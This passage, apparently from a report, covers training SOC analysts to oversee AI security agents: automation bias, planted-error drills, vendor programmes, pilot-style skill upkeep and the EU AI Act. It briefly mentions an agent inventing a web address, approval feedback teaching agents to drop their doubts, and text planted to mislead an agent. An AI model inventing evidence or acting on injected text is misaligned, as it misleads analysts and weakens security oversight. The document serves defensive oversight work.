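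How a SOC holds analysts accountable probably matters too. If it judges them by outcomes, it will rarely learn of a missed attack, and when it does, it may blame an analyst who checked carefully as much as one who did not look. It could instead pick a few closed tickets each week and ask the analyst which records supported the verdict. This rewards checking even when the agent was right, but it requires a supervisor who understands the answer and enough time for analysts to check.

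### Does supervising agents degrade the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect supervisors to lose the abilities they need because they no longer do the work themselves. If they are right, the benefits of a course taken before the agent arrives will fade as people supervise the agent.

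They also describe how weak supervision could make the agent worse. Developers often treat approvals as a sign of success and use them to improve their systems. A tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed reports, so the system learns to write more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. At the university SOC, analysts deleted the agent's expressions of doubt from 26 closing reports. An agent trained on those reports could learn to leave out doubts even when an alert justifies them.

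They recommend that companies developing agents build in pauses at important decisions, for instance by having reviewers record their own view first or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Developers should also ask for approval less often and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Organisations that use agents should train people, protect them from fatigue, keep up their skills through rotation and unaided practice, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. They should also make sure that reviewers don't personally benefit from approving the agent's work.

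Mitchell and colleagues reply to three opposing views. One is that the harm will be modest and temporary, since users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This reasonably explains why adaptation is harder, but it doesn't prove lasting damage. Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from other kinds of work, from developers' own accounts and from an early study of brain activity in essay writers. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill among experienced doctors.

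Others believe that better explanations and records of the agent's work will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people rarely study such records closely and that an explanation can itself mislead. A better interface also can't make a shift less exhausting or put a qualified person in the job. Still, the success of screenshots at the university SOC suggests that a small change to the tool can quickly make checking much easier.

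The most radical objection is that people won't need to supervise agents once developers have aligned them to reliably pursue what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human ratings rewards answers people like, including ones that make them less sceptical. A simpler reply is that even an aligned agent in a SOC can lack relevant information, as when the university's agent lacked the information that students often run Cloudflare tunnels.

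*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that collects plausible remedies from many fields but does not test them as a package. Some could conflict. For example, the time spent pausing before each decision adds to the workload that the organisation is supposed to reduce.

### What training can fix alone

Under the earlier rule, an analyst should check when p × d × L > c. Training can improve the analyst's estimate of p, the chance of an error, and raise d, the chance that a check reveals the error. It may also reduce c, the time and effort a check takes, by making analysts faster, but c depends more on the tool and the workload. Only incentives or a sense of responsibility make L, the company's loss from a missed attack, matter to the analyst.

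| Why the analyst misses an error | Can training fix it alone? |
|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise what the logs show | Yes, with enough practice |
| Doesn't know which alerts the agent often gets wrong | Yes, if the SOC rechecks verdicts to find out |
| Has no time to open the logs | Only if it makes checks much faster |
| Can't easily reach the evidence or correct the report | No, the tool has to change |
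| Gains more from speed than from accuracy | No, the targets have to change |
| Never sees the alerts that the agent closes | No, somebody has to sample them |

Bono's trial roughly indicates how much ordinary investigative training could help. Without the agent, 17% of analysts misjudged the attack, compared with 46% of those who saw the agent call it harmless. If the two groups were equally skilled, inability to recognise the attack explains at most 17 of those 46 percentage points. The other 29 come from analysts who could have recognised the attack but were misled by the agent's verdict. Training in how to review the agent's work might reduce these errors too, as an early failure did for the Berlin students, but so might different pay or more time.

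A SOC can make a similar comparison with its own staff. When an analyst approves a report with a planted error, a supervisor can return it, say that it contains a mistake, and allow as much time as the analyst needs to find it. An analyst who still can't find it needs training. If the analyst finds it within a few minutes, they already had the skill, and the supervisor should ask why they didn't use it the first time.

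## What deliberate reskilling programmes contain

Employers use "training" to mean tool instruction, general AI literacy courses (how models work and how they go wrong) and reskilling. In the SteamCleanup case, tool instruction would teach an analyst how to find the evidence behind the report, and a literacy course would explain that a model may write "confirmed" without good grounds. A reskilled analyst would notice that the agent never checked which program was running on the machine, run that search, and know which result would clear the machine.

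The quickest way to find out what a course teaches is to look at its final test. A quiz about menus tests tool instruction, and a quiz about invented facts tests literacy. In a test of reskilling, analysts review reports, some of them wrong, with access to the logs. Analysts need all three kinds of training, since they can't check evidence they can't find. But the 20-hour literacy course in the Pakistani trial did not protect doctors from bad advice, so a SOC shouldn't count such a course as preparation for reviewing reports.

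### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A reviewer first has to reconstruct the investigation. In CSO Online's *4 ways to prepare your SOC for agentic AI* (2026), Dov Yoran, who runs Command Zero, a seller of AI software for security investigations, says analysts who act on an agent's recommendation need to know what it asked, where it looked for answers and which evidence led to its conclusion. In the SteamCleanup case, the agent asked whether the outside server had a bad reputation, which internal address had contacted it, which device held that address and who owned the device. Listing these questions makes it much easier to see that the agent did not ask about the running program.

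An agent's answer also covers only the data it searched. A search of the past 24 hours can't find a connection made last week. If a log source stopped sending data on Tuesday, a search for Wednesday's activity returns nothing, and the agent may report that there was no further activity. The reviewer has to check what period each search covered and whether the log source was sending data throughout it.

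The next skill is looking for evidence against the conclusion. Ensar Seker, security chief at the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, told CSO Online that analysts should learn to ask, "What would make this conclusion wrong?" The question is most useful when the analyst names another explanation and works out which records would look different if that explanation were true.

| Possible explanation for the SteamCleanup alert | What the analyst should find |
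|---|---|
| A backdoor is running | An unfamiliar program making the connections |
| Ordinary software uses the same server | A known program, and similar traffic from other devices that have it |
| The stored pattern matched by accident | Other harmless traffic that matches the same pattern |

The agent's draft cited repeated connections as a sign of malware checking in. Ordinary software also connects repeatedly, for instance to look for updates, so the pattern does little to distinguish malware from ordinary software. The name of the program making the connections would help much more.

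Reviewers also need to know how their own agent tends to fail. A SOC can collect cases from its rechecks, such as the web address that the university's agent invented, and revise the list whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. Taylor, the Fortra analyst, uses the term "model intuition" for the ability to recognise output that feels right but has a faulty structure. Writing about the CSO Online article on his own site, he says companies should teach this skill and not expect analysts to pick it up on the job. The name is slightly misleading, because someone has to recheck the agent's verdicts to find out whether an analyst's intuition about it is right.

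Supplying local context means writing down what experienced staff know in a form the agent can use. Yoran recommends adding notes about user identities, keeping watch lists and documenting recurring false alarms. Such notes are hard to write well. A note that "Cloudflare tunnels are harmless" would fix the university's 15 false alarms, but it would also lead the agent to close an alert about an attacker who uses a tunnel. A safer note would limit the exception to students' own devices, label tunnels from servers as suspicious, and include a review date. The analyst should then run the agent on old cases, including real attacks, to see what else the note changes.

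Finally, Taylor wants analysts to learn to set limits on what an agent may do without approval, including when it may block a company's live network traffic or send messages outside the company. Analysts would write, version and review those limits as carefully as incident playbooks. Seker adds that an agent must never be able to extend its own authority without human approval. Good limits reflect how easily people can undo an action. Isolating one employee's laptop by mistake may lose that person an afternoon's work, while isolating a payment server could stop a whole business. Permission to close alerts also needs limits, based on the agent's measured record with each type of alert.

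These skills are all part of overseeing agents, which Yaich and colleagues describe as both working with them on live cases and designing and configuring them. An analyst who finds the same fault every week but can't change the agent's instructions is doing only the first of these.

Yoran thinks juniors can become effective by extending an agent's investigation even if they could not start one from scratch. That may be true when the agent has started in the right direction, but juniors still have to learn enough about the network and about attacks to notice when it hasn't. Yoran's company also benefits if customers believe that less experienced staff can use such tools.

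### DXC, Accenture and Virgin Atlantic

Most descriptions of company programmes come from the executives who run them. The most extensive programme described is at DXC Technology, an IT services company with more than 130,000 employees. Its security chief, Michael Baker, told CSO Online that he embedded experts from 7AI, which makes the company's SOC agents, in his security teams. Staff can also experiment with agents in LabX, a controlled environment, and follow an AI training track on the company's learning platform.

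Embedded experts can answer a question while the analyst still has the case open, and they probably know the product's weaknesses better than an outside trainer. But they work for the vendor, which wants its customers to use the agents more. A SOC that copies this arrangement could ask one of its own senior analysts to teach the part about doubting the agents' results.

Baker also represents a seller, since DXC and 7AI launched a joint service for other companies in August 2025, according to 7AI's *One of the world's largest, most successful agentic security deployments*. A July 2026 DXC announcement likewise describes LabX as a unit that designs and builds AI systems for customers.

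DXC's accounts of what happened to its junior analysts don't quite agree. Baker (2026) wrote in March that the company had reduced its reliance on tier 1 analysts "by 100%" and moved people to work such as threat hunting, the search for attackers that alerts have missed. He said this was not a plan to replace staff, and that dealing with their hesitation took patience. In September, DXC's *We went first* (2026) stated that tier 1 work still exists but no longer has to define an analyst's role. Both accounts could be true if a few tier 1 tasks remain but nobody does them full time.

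*We went first* reports that the agents automate 99% of alerts, cut investigation time by 67.5% and reach over 95% accuracy in remediation, the repair work after an attack. None of these figures measures whether analysts catch the agents' mistakes, or whether trained staff catch more of them than untrained staff. DXC stress-tested the system to find where it fails. Those failures would make good training cases, but the company describes using them to shape the service it sells.

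DXC executive Chris Drumgoole liked 7AI's product because the company could plug it in "without having to re-engineer everything", according to CRN's *DXC, 7AI Partner On Agentic AI Security Operations Service*. But an agent that leaves every process in place can still change an analyst's job from investigating to reviewing. A company that judges the need for training by how much software it had to change will underestimate how much training its analysts need.

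Accenture, which sells consulting and security services, began with formal courses. Damon McDougald, who leads its cybersecurity services worldwide, attended a boot camp run by Anthropic and then sent members of his team. He told CSO Online that Anthropic's courses include practice environments where security staff can enter prompts, analyse the responses and refine the prompts. He also advises security chiefs to write training plans and give staff time away from other work to learn, but doesn't say how many hours that takes. The protected time is probably the most useful part for an overloaded SOC, because analysts who have to train between alerts will tend to put the training off. The courses come from a company that sells the models, and refining prompts is closer to operating a tool than to checking its conclusions.

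Virgin Atlantic took a much less structured approach. John White, then its security chief, gave a junior employee a new agent tool and very little direction. Within a couple of days, the employee was building his own automated workflows, and he later asked to become a workflow specialist. White, who now works for Torq, the tool's maker, cites this as evidence that attitudes can change quickly.

The trial suggests that a motivated beginner can learn to operate such a tool without a course. But it involved one person, whom White had chosen, and building a workflow that runs is a different skill from noticing when its answer is wrong. Free experimentation might also produce early successes that lead people to stop checking. A SOC could let analysts experiment freely and add a second task, such as finding three inputs that make the new workflow fail.

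All three executives are enthusiastic, but none reports how well staff caught errors before and after training. Chris Cochran of SANS came closer to describing what is missing when he told CSO Online that staff should learn to recognise how AI goes wrong as well as how to use it. SANS sells security training, so he too has something to gain, but the experiments on practice with failures support his advice.

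### Exercises that build and keep the skills

The simplest exercise is unaided investigation. The trainer takes a solved case, hides the agent's report and gives the analyst the original alert and access to the logs. The analyst writes down a verdict, how confident they are and which records support it before seeing the true outcome and the agent's report. Many systems delete old logs after a few months, so the SOC has to save the relevant records with each case to keep it usable for this exercise.

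Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. The cases should include both ordinary ones and some that the agent got wrong, so that analysts don't learn to expect an error every time.

In a planted-error exercise, a trainer might use a case in which an attacker logged in from abroad with an employee's password. The trainer alters the report to call the login harmless because the employee was travelling, although the travel calendar shows her at home. If an analyst approves the report, the trainer returns the case within minutes and asks which record would have tested the travel claim. Analysts should learn more from finding the calendar entry themselves than from hearing that they failed. The Berlin experiments suggest that some planted errors should be attacks among the closed alerts.

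Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an analyst who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training. Which of these helps depends on why the analyst missed the error. They also propose testing the agent directly, for example by deleting a file and then asking the agent to summarise it. The analyst sees at first hand whether the agent reports the missing file or invents a summary.

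Rotation moves people between reviewing and other work. In a team of ten, two analysts at a time could leave the review queue for a week to investigate closed alerts by hand, so each analyst does this one week in five. At six hours a day and 13 minutes per alert, they would recheck about 55 of the 195 alerts the agent closes daily. Under the earlier assumptions about missed attacks, the team would find one roughly every 59 days, compared with every 160 days when it rechecked 20 alerts a day. Rotation would therefore maintain analysts' skills and provide information about the agent. It takes up two full-time posts, so it is practical only if the agent has freed at least that much time.

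Juniors need more of this practice than anyone else. White told CSO Online that newcomers to security will have to take a different route now that agents do the entry-level work, but he did not describe one. Juniors could learn from alerts that the agent has already handled. For the first three months, a junior could investigate ten closed alerts a day without seeing the agent's verdict, then open the report and compare. That would be about 600 alerts in 60 working days. A senior analyst would review the alerts where the junior's verdict differed from the agent's. If there were two a day and each took ten minutes to resolve, this would take the senior 20 minutes a day.

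Juniors may assume the agent is always right and learn its mistakes, and nobody will notice when both reach the same wrong verdict. The ten daily cases should therefore include some whose outcome people have established independently of the agent. After three months, juniors could start reviewing reports with a senior colleague, then take sole responsibility for one type of alert at a time after passing a test on it. No study has compared this route with the old one, and it works only if employers still hire juniors before needing their output.

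### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have the longest experience of keeping people in practice at a job that a machine normally does. The autopilot controls most of a routine flight, but the pilots must be able to take over. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to serve on a flight. Since March 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly manually at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and through instrument departures and arrivals.

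The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also encourages practice during normal flights. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, it warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual skills, and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Its 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, gives airlines more detailed advice on how to do this. Neither document is binding, unlike the rules on take-offs and simulator training.

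There is good evidence that recent practice matters. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The pilots already worked on different fleets, so other differences between them may also have contributed to the result.

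*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) is even more relevant to analysts. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument. These problems were related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

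Analysts may remember how to search a log long after they have become worse at deciding which log to search. If so, unaided practice should concentrate on that decision. A trainer could still let the agent write the queries, as long as the analyst chooses what to look for and interprets the results.

There is much less evidence that the airline programmes prevent accidents. Accidents are so rare, and have so many causes, that researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of manual practice. The US transportation department's inspector general also reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. A SOC can avoid that problem by recording unaided cases as it records any other ticket. It should also specify how difficult those cases must be, because they will tend to be easy if the only requirement is to complete three every 90 days.

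Most SOCs have no equivalent of the regulator that can ground pilots, but they can use saved cases as a cheap version of the simulators that reproduce rare emergencies for pilots. An analyst can replay the same attack as often as necessary without endangering anyone.

### A twelve-week programme for ten analysts

The following plan is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole. Ten analysts each train for four hours a week. Two train each weekday, leaving eight available for work.

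| Week | Exercise | To pass, the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting test: review 24 reports, eight of them wrong, and investigate four cases by hand | No pass mark |
| 2 | Reconstruct the agent's searches in eight old reports | Names the missing search in six |
| 3 | Look for rival explanations in six cases | Names one, and a record that would test it, in five |
| 4 | Investigate nine cases without the agent | Reaches the right verdict with supporting records in seven |
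| 5 | Study the agent's errors from past rechecks | Identifies the three alert types it gets wrong most often |
| 6 | Review 24 reports, eight of them wrong, with feedback after each | Catches three of the last four errors |
| 7 | Recheck 16 closed alerts that include four planted attacks | Finds three of the attacks |
| 8 | Write local notes for the agent and rerun it on 20 old cases | Corrects the intended mistake without causing a missed attack |
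| 9 | Write limits for the agent, then stop it after it isolates the wrong server | Stops it within five minutes and restores the server |
| 10 | Handle 40 alerts during a simulated outage, with time for about 18 | Picks out and recognises both real attacks |
| 11 | Review ten cases, three with text planted to mislead the agent | Finds and reports two of the three |
| 12 | Final test, in the same form as week 1 | Catches six of eight errors, rejects at most two of 16 correct reports, and solves three of four cases by hand |

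Analysts practise reconstructing and questioning an investigation before they meet many planted errors, so that feedback on a missed error gives them something specific to improve. They write notes and limits later because doing so requires some knowledge of how the agent fails.

The SOC needs two versions of the test, and should give half the analysts version A first and the other half version B. Otherwise, an easier second test could be mistaken for improvement. If ten analysts each review eight errors, the team has 80 chances to catch an error in each round. If its catch rate rose from 50% to 70%, the 95% interval for the gain would run from roughly 5 to 35 percentage points. The training would look worthwhile, provided the team did not also start rejecting many more correct reports. Analysts might still do better partly because they had seen this kind of test before. To check, the SOC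 could have five of them start the training three months later and compare the two groups, though with so few people only a large difference would stand out.

Individual results are much less certain. An analyst who catches 80% of such errors in the long run has about an 80% chance of catching at least six of eight, so about one in five of these analysts would fail that part by bad luck. An analyst who catches only half would still pass it about 14% of the time. Allowing a second attempt raises the chances of passing to 96% and 27%. A failure should therefore lead to more practice and another test, not a mark on the person's record.

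Training ten people for four hours a week takes 40 hours of staff time a week, about one full-time post, and 480 hours over the whole programme. The weekly total is slightly less than the 43 hours it would take to triage a single day's 200 alerts by hand. Having a senior analyst lead half of each session would add ten hours a week. Preparing about 40 flawed reports and attack cases, at 45 minutes each, takes another 30 hours, though a SOC can reuse them for later groups.

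A third of the reports in the tests are wrong, far more than in real work, so the final test measures what people can do when they expect errors. To learn whether they keep checking, the SOC would have to plant occasional errors in their daily work and repeat the test after six months. The pilots' results suggest that some practice should continue too. If each analyst worked one unaided case a week, at up to an hour per case, it would take up to ten hours of the team's time a week, or a quarter of a full-time post.

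### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act includes a general duty on AI literacy and stricter rules on human oversight. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, so older guidance on either may be out of date.

Article 4 applies to every organisation that uses AI in its work, whatever the system's level of risk. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* gives the original wording, which required measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Under the new wording, organisations must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the old text also asked only for best efforts.

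A SOC that uses agents in the EU has therefore had a training duty since February 2025. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the duty also covers contractors who operate the agent for the SOC, and the Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

Article 4 does not specify what the training must contain. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act requires no set format and no certificate. It suggests starting with the basics, moving on to the systems the organisation uses, and finishing with training for specific roles. It also recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if harm results. These records would probably help a company show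 that it took measures, but they would not show that its analysts can catch a wrong verdict.

Article 4 requires organisations to take account of their staff's knowledge and the setting in which they use the AI. A general chatbot video would therefore be hard to defend as the only preparation for people who approve security verdicts, although the article does not explicitly require anything like the twelve-week plan.

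Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

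These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure. Rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before the December date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

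Most SOC agents will probably stay outside Article 14 even then. The Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as high-risk safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a very similar example of a system that is not high-risk. It describes a system that monitors an energy grid's networks, alerts security staff to possible intrusions, and works independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that could also shut down grid equipment would be a less clear case.

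Tools that watch employees are another possible exception. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system used exclusively to protect company property and assets does not count as monitoring workers, but one that evaluates how likely employees are to break workplace rules can. An agent that looks for stolen passwords would normally not be high-risk, but it could be if it also gave managers a risk score for each employee. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The guidelines are a draft and may change.

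The same draft could affect how a SOC supervises its reviewers. An AI system that rates analysts' speed or quality of work for their managers may be high-risk. The Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a tool that assesses progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee. A SOC that wants to measure how carefully its reviewers check would therefore face a simpler legal position if a trainer scored the tests without AI.

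### The NICE framework and certificates

US federal law appears to have no general equivalent of Article 4 for private employers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary guide, the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which describes jobs by the tasks, knowledge and skills they involve. Federal agencies use it to classify their cybersecurity posts. The defensive cybersecurity role it defines covers much of what SOC analysts do, and the framework treats AI security as a separate area of competence.

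The framework can help a SOC rewrite a job description. The SOC could replace a task such as "look up the reputation of external addresses" with "identify searches missing from an agent's investigation", then list the knowledge the new task requires. But the framework doesn't set training hours or a pass mark, so the employer has to decide how good a reviewer must be.

Some certificates in AI security are now available. ISACA, a professional association, introduced its Advanced in AI Security Management certificate in 2025 for people who already hold a senior security qualification. CompTIA followed in 2026 with SecAI+, which covers the use of AI in security work but focuses more on protecting AI systems from attack. Both may help an employer judge what an applicant knows. Neither exam uses the employer's own agent, logs or network, so a newly certified analyst would still need to practise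 on local cases before reviewing alone.
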